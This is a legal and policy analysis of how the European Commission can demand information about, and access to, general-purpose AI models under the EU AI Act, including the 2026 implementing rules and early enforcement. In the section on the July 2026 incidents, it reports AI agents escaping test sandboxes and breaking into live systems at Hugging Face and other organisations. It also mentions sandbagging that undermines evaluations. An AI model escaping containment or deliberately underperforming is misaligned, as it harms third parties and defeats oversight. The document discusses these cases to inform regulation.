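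Other rules make a surprise demand less likely. The access decision must give reasons and a deadline, and EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a provider could ask why a request for documents would not have been enough. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under which a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it, unless the matter is too urgent. The Commission has also promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" in its guidelines. It can depart from that promise for a good reason, and a specific warning about a dangerous ability would probably be one.

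### Models that are not yet on the market

The Act is much less clear about whether the Commission can demand access to a model before its release. Article 92 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not mention release, so the answer depends on the Act's definitions and scope.

 

The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market or a system is in service. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

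Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. A provider may have to notify the Commission of a model before training is finished, and the recitals (the Act's explanatory preamble) expect providers to manage systemic risk along the model's whole lifecycle. The Commission's guidelines say that some providers may receive access requests "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which the Commission takes to begin with pre-training. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question. The answer is likely to depend on what the company has done with the model.

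The Commission's case for demanding access is strongest for an unreleased version of a model already on sale. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share their weights, would therefore count as one model, along with any helpful-only snapshot from the same run.

A separate model that the company uses only internally is a harder case. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system, even inside its own offices, and that Article 2(8) exempts only the work before that. The Commission's guidelines partly support this view. They treat a model as marketed if the company uses it in processes essential to a service it sells, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*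 (2024) adds that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. But that exception concerns a provider that has built the model into a system and put the system into service. A company that used the model only in California could still argue that it had done neither in the EU.

The Commission has the weakest case for demanding access when a new model is still in training or testing. The company may have to tell the Commission that the model exists, but the definition gives the company a good argument for refusing access. This gap matters because the model may already be able to do harm at that stage, and how far the Act covers incidents before release became disputed in 2026.

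### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model but does not require outside testing. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, with two main exceptions. They need not do so if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

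The company chooses these evaluators, and the commitment does not entitle the Commission to use the model. The AI Office instead receives the company's safety framework and a report on each model. In its guidelines, the Commission says it will take into account that outside evaluation is still a young field with inconsistent methods, so it may be lenient at first about the quality of the tests.

A company that signs the Code of Practice is still subject to Articles 91 and 92, but the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine in recognition of commitments they have carried out. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show that it meets them in some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, such a company may receive more requests for information and access,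 because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

### One provider through the whole sequence

Suppose Halden, an imaginary Canadian company, decides in January 2027 to train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sell it in Europe through an API. It has not signed the Code.

Halden must notify the Commission within two weeks, give its estimate of the computation and explain how it arrived at the figure. Halden argues that the model will trail its rivals and should not count as having systemic risk. The Commission sends Halden a draft decision, considers its reply and rejects the argument. Halden's extra duties have applied throughout this process.

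In June Halden releases the model. Halden does not need the Commission's approval, because the Act does not make release conditional on an evaluation. It has sent the AI Office a comparison of its own measures with the Code's, which shows that no outsider tested the model. In an informal dialogue, officials ask about the company's biology tests, and Halden says that a helpful-only version scored poorly on questions about dangerous viruses.

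The Commission then requests information under Article 91. The documents show that Halden's staff tested the helpful-only version for two days and made little effort to improve their prompts. The low score might reflect the model's knowledge or poor testing, and the Commission cannot tell which from the documents. Because the information is insufficient, the Commission can now rely on the compliance ground. If Halden had admitted that it never tested for this danger, the Commission might already have had enough to find a breach without evaluating the model.

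The AI Office consults the Board and may hold a structured dialogue with Halden about which versions of the model exist. The Commission then issues an access decision and appoints outside experts to run the tests. Article 78 requires officials to keep Halden's trade secrets confidential. Customers can keep using the model in the meantime.

If the experts find that the model outperforms trained virologists and that its safeguards are easy to get around, Article 93 lets the Commission require Halden to reduce the risk, provided an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also require Halden to restrict the model's sale, or to withdraw or recall the model. If Halden offers during a structured dialogue to strengthen its safeguards, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

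If the scientific panel had sent an alert in July, after independent researchers showed that Halden's model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, the Commission could have relied on the systemic-risk ground and demanded access without first asking for documents. If the same warning had come in April, two months before release, Halden could have refused access by arguing that its model was not yet on the market. The Commission would then have had to defend its broader reading of the Act in court or wait until Halden released the model in June.

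## What a European access decision can require

Article 92 of the AI Act, the provision on access, mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", and leaves the details to the European Commission. The Commission supplied them in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). An implementing regulation is binding, but it may not go beyond the law that authorises it. This one governs both how the Commission evaluates a model and how it conducts a case that may end in a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

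The Commission had published a draft on 12 March and taken comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, quoted much of the draft. The table compares the draft with the final text.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between access and purpose | None in the list of types of access | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
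| Logs of the Commission's tests | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to disable them |
| Experts' contracts with AI companies | Commission looks at the previous 12 months | Commission looks at the previous 12 months or more |
| Experts' declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Provider's objection to an expert | No procedure | Provider may send reasoned observations |
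| Minimum time to reply before a fine | 14 days | 21 days |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Still possible, but without those words |

Two trade associations wanted much narrower powers: CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, and BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the broad powers and asked for more. The Actuarial Association of Europe called the draft a "well-structured procedural framework" in its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026).

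### What the decision must specify

An access decision must set out the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and the time limit for providing it. The Act separately requires the Commission to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. A company that receives a decision should therefore be able to compare the access demanded with the stated purpose.

The decision may also set minimum technical requirements, including latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time). Evaluators who want to make 200,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards would need more than five months at 50 attempts an hour, but just over four days at 2,000 an hour. Without a throughput requirement, a provider could comply with the decision but limit evaluators to so few attempts that they don't have time to finish their tests.

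A decision addressed to Halden, the imaginary provider from the previous section, might give it three weeks to set up API access to the helpful-only version of its model. The access would have to last 30 days, run at a stated throughput and have no filter on biology questions. If the evaluators suspected that the model was concealing knowledge, the decision might also require access to its activations.

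The Implementing Regulation sets no minimum period between the decision and the deadline. The Commission must take account of all the interests concerned, including the provider's right to be heard and the need for a speedy investigation. The provider can ask for an extension by giving reasons before the deadline, and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

The Commission can also decide how long evaluators keep their access. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response, recommended evaluation periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk, with a right to extend them. The final text contains no such rule, so long evaluations are possible, but evaluators are not guaranteed more time than they have had under voluntary agreements.

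### How far inside the company access can reach

Article 2 lists the types of access that a decision may include:

- access through an API;
- "internal access", which the Implementing Regulation does not define;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system state during an interaction with the model.

The access the European Commission requests may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and, under wording added in the final text, is not limited to these levels. If a company's own researchers can read a model's activations or use a version without safeguards, the Commission can ask for the same access.

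The main limit is that the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Checking whether a company has an adequate copyright policy would hardly justify access to the weights, but searching for a backdoor might. BSA (2026) had complained that the draft contained no such test. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, proposed "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", PPC Land reported. "Appropriate" is looser than "necessary", but the Act and the general EU principle of proportionality still apply, so a provider could argue that a less intrusive form of access would be enough.

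Uuk defended access to weights and infrastructure by citing METR's preliminary 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR had warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model) and that it had limited access to information needed to interpret the results. Uuk concluded that testers could not have detected such underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning.

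BSA wanted the Commission to drop source code, weights and employee-level access, partly because of security and trade-secret risks. It argued that controlled API access, joint testing or secure environments on the developer's side would be enough, and that the Code of Practice does not require signatories to give outside evaluators the weights. The comparison with the Code is weak, because the Code covers tests by evaluators the company has chosen. But the Commission can still use BSA's preferred methods, and they would be appropriate for many questions.

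A provider may be unable to give officials access to all the infrastructure that hosts its model. It may sell the model through another company's cloud service and have no contractual right to let officials into that company's systems. Once it has published the weights, thousands of organisations may be running copies that it does not control. BSA asked the Commission to limit the duty to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the final text still refers simply to the infrastructure "used for hosting" the model. A provider that cannot give access to a third party's servers would have a strong defence against a fine, but it would have to make that argument after receiving the decision.

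BSA also feared that officials could change how a live model behaves by using the power to "modify" the system state. The final wording refers to modification "during interaction with the model", which fits an evaluator who alters activations in a test session to see how the answers change. It does not expressly require evaluators to work on a separate copy, so a careful provider would ask for this as one of the conditions.

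The Implementing Regulation also does not mention helpful-only versions. Uuk had asked the Commission to state that its powers cover both a version that shows the model's underlying abilities and the version with safeguards. Employee-level access probably covers a helpful-only version that already exists, but a provider without one could argue that it need not build it. The Commission might reply that the provider must remove obstacles to the evaluation, including refusals.

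### Obstacles and logs

Providers must ensure that the access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A technical constraint might be a low limit on queries or a filter that blocks questions about viruses. Other constraints could include contract terms, such as a ban on trying to bypass safeguards or a rule that a company employee must approve each test. Whether a safeguard counts as an obstacle depends on whether the evaluators are testing the safeguards or the model's underlying abilities.

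The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A provider could use such logs to learn which questions the evaluators asked and which weaknesses they were looking for, and then train the model to do well on those questions without making it safer in general. Uuk welcomed the power for this reason.

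CCIA Europe replied in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that companies need logs for security and to comply with other laws, and that switching them off conflicts with the Act's cybersecurity duty for models with systemic risk. BSA argued that without logs, a provider cannot check whether officials have used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe suggested controlled evaluation environments instead, and BSA suggested a logging procedure agreed between officials and the provider.

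The objections are strongest where evaluators can reach the weights or the company's servers, because an intruder could exploit a period without records. They are weaker for an API test, where mainly the content of the prompts is at stake. The final wording leaves room for a compromise in which the company records who connected and when but not what they asked. The Commission dropped the draft's demand that providers "remove" logging measures, so a company can switch them back on after the evaluation without rebuilding them.

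### The independent experts

The Commission normally selects its outside experts through a public call for expressions of interest and can keep a list of successful applicants for later evaluations. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments from the panel, arguing that the Act tasks the panel with warning the AI Office about risks but not with conducting evaluations. The legal argument fails because Article 92 of the Act expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. The concern about impartiality is more serious, because the Implementing Regulation does not prevent a panel member who helped write an alert about a model from then testing it.

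When it assesses whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- previous appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

The experts must stay independent throughout their appointment and declare their interests. The Commission only has to take past ties into account, so it could still appoint an evaluator who had advised the company eight months earlier.

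Uuk considered these rules weaker than those of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars its experts from having worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare interests from the previous five years. Uuk accepted that AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, so he proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028 and tightening the rules after that. He also wanted evaluators to wait 12 months before taking a job with a provider, so that they would not be tempted to write a favourable report for a future employer. The final text has no such waiting period.

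Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain appropriate security throughout their appointment. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have, or can use, adequate security procedures. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also protects professional secrets, even after an expert's duties end, and Article 78(2) of the Act requires authorities to secure the data they collect and delete it when they no longer need it. CCIA Europe wanted verified security to be a strict condition of appointment, because a single expert might see the secrets of several competing companies.

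A provider can send the Commission reasoned observations if it believes that an expert lacks the required independence, expertise or ability to work objectively. The provider cannot veto the appointment, but the Commission "may" end it if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the problem. The evaluation can continue while the Commission decides. The provision on ending appointments cites paragraph 4, although the right to send observations is in paragraph 5. This drafting error is unlikely to change the provision's meaning.

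### What refusal costs

Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation. The same maximum applies to a provider that breaks the Act's rules on models, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or fails to carry out corrective measures. The maximum is the larger of two figures:

maximum fine = the higher of 3% × worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

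The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5 per cent of its turnover. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company's turnover, the larger the share of it the maximum fine represents, and a start-up with no sales could still be fined up to €15 million.

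These are maximum fines. The Commission must set a proportionate amount based on how serious the conduct was and how long it lasted, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, a company that makes only 2 per cent of its sales in Europe could face a fine larger than its annual European revenue, and might prefer to leave the EU market. A company that depends on European customers has more reason to comply, though it may still weigh the likely fine against the damage from revealing a serious fault.

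Paying the fine does not give the evaluators access to the model. The Commission would still need the company's cooperation, or some way to keep the model off the market until the company cooperated.

### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation may provide that pressure. It lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including preventing a provider from making a model available on the market. The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and that the provider appears, on first examination, to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement).

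A company's refusal to give access could count as the infringement, but the Commission would need other evidence of danger to show urgency, such as an alert from the scientific panel or published research. If it had both, it could act without waiting for an evaluation that the company was blocking, whereas its ordinary power under Article 93 to order a company to reduce a risk depends on an evaluation.

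CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no authority to create this power. In its view, the AI Act and the 2019 market surveillance regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not against the models inside them. An implementing regulation cannot extend the law it implements. The association also objected that providers have no express right to be heard first, and that suspending one model could disrupt every product built on it.

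Uuk supported the power and wanted it broadened. He asked the Commission to confirm that it covers models already on sale, and to allow interim measures after proceedings begin, not only before. He called the existing limit on timing arbitrary because investigations of complex models may take a long time. The Commission kept the provision without either side's changes. The argument about its legal basis is substantial, and the first company to receive such an order would probably take it to the Court of Justice.

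### The provider's defence and the time limits

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence if they are proportionate. BSA thought written arguments might not be enough in a dispute about how a model works. It asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, as in EU competition cases, but the final text includes neither.

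The 21 days apply only to the fine, so a company does not get three weeks to contest an access decision before it has to comply. According to PPC Land, AI & Partners had criticised the lack of a way to challenge the terms of access in advance, and the Implementing Regulation still contains none. A provider must rely on its general procedural rights under the Act, ask for more time or go to court.

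Once it has the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets blacked out. Only a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full documents. If any of these advisers go to work for the provider or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must tell the Commission. The provider cannot see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel.

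The company's right to see the Commission's file matters more if the Commission has had logging switched off, because the company may then first learn how evaluators tested its model by reading the file. If the evaluation leads to no proceedings, the company has no right to see it. The public has no right to the results either. Uuk asked the Commission to publish redacted summaries of its evaluations, but the final text does not require this.

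The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if it continues, from the day it stops. The five years start again with any step in the investigation, such as a request for information or access, an invitation to a structured dialogue, or the opening of proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. If Halden refused access until 1 September 2028, the Commission would at first have until September 2033 to fine it. If the Commission opened proceedings in June 2031, the limit would move to June 2036, and further steps could extend it to September 2038 at the latest. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

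### Inspections and daily penalties

When it supervises providers of general-purpose models, the Commission cannot enter their offices to look for evidence, as competition authorities can, or charge them for each day they fail to obey an order, as many regulators can. The Act's section on this supervision, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the 2026 amendments marked, provides for requests for information, evaluations and access to the model, but not for inspections of premises.

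The Implementing Regulation mentions periodic penalty payments only in its rules on limitation periods, which do not create a power to impose them. Uuk pointed out that neither the draft nor Article 101 sets out when the Commission may impose such payments, by what procedure or up to what amount, whereas the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets do. The Commission did not add these rules to the final text.

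In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office powers to inspect companies and to order access to their AI systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a court's authorisation where national law requires it. It can also order a company to give access to the system and explain it.

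The new Article 75c allows periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day that it refuses to submit to an inspection or comply with certain other orders. The wording is awkward, but on the most natural reading a company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe about €5.5 million a day. After 219 days the total would equal the highest single fine for refusing access to a model.

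Many leading developers sell both a model and a chatbot built on it, so the AI Office could inspect a developer's European offices while investigating its chatbot. The inspection power covers only the supervision of AI systems, so the office would need a genuine question about whether the chatbot complies with the Act. A company could challenge an inspection whose real purpose was to gain access to the model. The power also applies only within the EU, so officials could not enter a data centre in the United States where the weights were stored. A developer that sells only API access to its model, and has no product of its own built on it, would generally fall outside the new powers.

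## How the European powers have been used

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies and a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public report that it had issued an access decision, evaluated a model under Article 92, opened formal proceedings or fined a provider. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to two of the most advanced American models by September, but through negotiation.

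### The incidents of July 2026

The Commission's powers began a few weeks after AI agents had broken out of tests at two companies. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well they can exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to be isolated. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* recounts that on 9 July an agent used a previously unknown flaw in a software package server to reach the internet. The agents then attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, which later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. In response, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems. A configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or services that required no login. *Europe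 Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case that Google disclosed in September, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing login details.

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". It gained the power to do so on 2 August.

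### The first requests for information

Published accounts disagree about when the Commission sent its first requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Borak (2026) of MLex, a regulatory news service, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. She published it that weekend, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star.

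The accounts also differ on how many companies received which questions. Both the analysis on Mondaq and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by Euractiv, say that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported in October that Virkkunen spoke of about 10 companies in one group and about 20 in the other. Her figures fit the Commission's statement to AFP that it had written to more than 30 companies in all.

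| | Safety and security | Training data and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies, according to Virkkunen | About 10 | About 20 |
| Recipients | Developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal compliance dialogues |
| Questions | How the company prevents people or AI systems from stealing its models; what access it gives outside evaluators and how it acts on their advice; how it monitors use after release | How the company complies with EU copyright law; a detailed summary of the data it trained on |

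Some companies may have received both sets, since Mätzler describes the safety questions as additional ones for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She had earlier said that the Commission did not write to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

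The copyright questions concerned a duty that some of the largest developers had not met. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked in March for the training data summaries that the Act requires. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They found five from others, mostly open-source developers, and judged four adequate. Small teams had managed to write summaries, so cost is unlikely to explain why the large companies had not. At that time the Commission could not yet penalise anyone for failing to publish one.

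The safety questions are more relevant to model access, but they concerned the access companies give to others. As far as any account shows, the Commission did not ask to use the models itself. It enclosed guidance on how companies should arrange outside evaluation, and Virkkunen told journalists that good evaluation needs expert staff and enough time. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes her as saying the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts. Her statement goes further than the Act, which leaves outside testing to the Code of Practice. The difference matters little for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both signed the Code. A provider that had not signed could answer that it tests its models adequately with its own staff.

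### Were the "simple" requests binding?

According to Mätzler, the Commission titled the August letters "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and can be fined only for a false or misleading reply. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. The amended AI Act makes the same distinction for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. If the distinction also applied to models, the recipients could have ignored the letters.

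Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which governs requests about general-purpose models, provides for only one kind of request and obliges the provider to supply the information. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply, and does not require a formal decision first. A law firm writing on Mondaq reads the Act the same way and warns that ignoring a request can lead to a fine.

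The Commission has taken the same position in public. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory". *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung, described the requests to Chinese companies as binding. The August requests were therefore almost certainly compulsory, whatever their title.

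The word "simple" in the title could still help a company that had failed to reply. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, and a lawyer might argue that the company had reasonably understood "simple" in its competition-law sense. Article 91 adds to the confusion because the Commission's request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers but need not mention the fine for failing to reply. No court has had to decide this. By November the companies asked about safety had replied, Virkkunen said, and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

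### How ENISA obtained Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The Commission began seeking access to Anthropic's strongest cyber model months before it had any power to demand it. In spring 2026 Anthropic was offering the model, Claude Mythos Preview (the predecessor of Mythos 5), only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. UK AISI had tested it, but no EU body had. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without reaching agreement. OpenAI had meanwhile volunteered access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

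Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say whether the Commission had formally asked Anthropic for access. He said that once the new powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, IAPP reported. Anthropic had declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice.

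Anthropic had offered ENISA access by June, but ENISA did not start testing for some time. On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to another AFP report, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). He said ENISA had previously received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, but did not say when.

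The Commission waited three to five months for access to Mythos, depending on when the count starts. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners. Talks about the earlier Mythos Preview were well under way by early May and had probably begun in April, which makes the whole negotiation about five months long. Anthropic was not responsible for all of the delay, since US export controls kept Mythos 5 off the market for about two weeks in June.

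Regnier did not announce the terms on which ENISA received either model. Outsiders therefore do not know whether its testers have versions without safeguards, whether they can see anything beyond the models' outputs, or how long their access will last. They also do not know whether ENISA may pass its findings to the AI Office for use in enforcement. A company might reasonably insist that ENISA not do so, since the company's help with cyber defence could otherwise become evidence against it.

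Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access and did not mention any legal power. The Commission's power to demand access had been in force for more than five weeks by then, but there is no sign that the Commission used it. ENISA is a separate agency that cannot demand models under the Act.

The power may still have influenced the result. Anthropic knew that the Commission intended to insist if necessary, which gave it a reason to settle on its own terms before a formal demand. But this explains OpenAI's first offer less well, because OpenAI made it in May without prompting. OpenAI had a commercial reason to appear more open than Anthropic, whose refusal to share Mythos was then attracting criticism in Brussels.

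### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

In October the dispute over the July incidents turned to the Act's scope. According to Hardwareluxx's summary, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission had found the voluntary information from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate and wanted detailed answers. Some outlets, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, called this an investigation, but the article describes only requests for information. krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* explains that such requests are the first step towards a possible investigation.

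Several legal experts argued that the Act did not apply to the incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese legal writer Zhang Ying, bases this argument on the Act's definitions, which exclude models still in research or development and count a company as a provider only once it places a model on the EU market. A company that is only testing a model may therefore not yet have to assess its risks or report serious incidents. Zhang considers this a structural gap because the models that escaped were in internal testing.

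A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a broader view. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would become applicable if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This reading would close an obvious gap, but it is hard to find in the Act's text. Under the Act's definitions, scope depends on what the company does with the model rather than on what the model does, and a company whose agent escapes has not offered anybody a product.

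The Commission has two other arguments. Hardwareluxx notes that the exclusion for testing does not cover tests under real-world conditions, and an agent loose on the internet certainly operates in the real world. However, an accidental break-in hardly fits the Act's definition of real-world testing, which is a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose to gather data.

The better argument is that OpenAI had already released one of the models. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), one of the two models that broke out was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. OpenAI put the GPT-5.6 family, including Sol, on general release on 9 July. Under its own guidelines, the Commission could treat the version in the test as part of the released model and ask how OpenAI managed Sol's risks, without relying on the official's theory. The argument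 would not cover a separate model that OpenAI had never released.

OpenAI could also argue that a fine for the Hugging Face attack would punish it retroactively, because the Commission could not yet impose fines in July. That argument would not protect a company that gave misleading answers in the autumn, and it would be weaker for incidents after 2 August or faults that continued past that date.

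Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad reading to lead to its first legal clashes with the companies. A company could contest that reading before any fine by refusing to answer, because Article 91 covers only information necessary to assess compliance with the Act. It would have to argue that a test outside the Act's scope can have no bearing on compliance. A provider that also sells advanced models in Europe would find this difficult to argue, since a failure to contain its agents is relevant to whether its security is adequate in general.

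### The November questions

On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon. According to ECO, she said both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

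Virkkunen gave a second reason that is harder to address with a letter. She said that the companies, and not only these two, sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Anthropic's experience in July supports her. It discovered its three break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs after OpenAI's case had become public. Officials using an information power can obtain only what a company knows or can find out, so the quality of the answers depends on how well the company monitors its agents. Officials who could inspect the logs or run the models themselves would depend less on that monitoring.

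The two rounds of questions have also brought the Commission closer to being able to demand access on the compliance ground, which it can do only if the answers to its formal requests are insufficient. Virkkunen's complaint about the missing overall picture suggests she was dissatisfied with the incident reports, but she did not say that the formal replies were insufficient. She said that the AI Office could also open investigations and noted that several US states were already investigating.

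There is no sign that the Commission has issued an access decision since. Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a sanction, and Mätzler's article, published on 2 December, discusses only the requests. The Commission does not have to publish the results of an evaluation, so it could conceivably have issued a decision without announcing it. But a dispute with a leading developer would be difficult to keep quiet for long, and Virkkunen has discussed each step with the press.

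### Staff and test facilities

If the Commission demanded access, it would need skilled staff to use it. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in the spring that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan reported in late July that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36. The figures of over 40 and 36 may refer to the same unit at different times or to different groups of staff. On 31 July Fortune (2026) reported that the office was to gain another 38 people to monitor AI companies.

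Even the larger figure is small for the work. If all 36 evaluators only read the replies to the August safety questions, the AI Office would have between three and four people for each company. The same staff would also have to prepare any access decision, build tests for dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and defend the results against the company's specialists. The Commission may appoint independent experts for an evaluation. It has also chosen Alessandro Abate, a University of Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and his work includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

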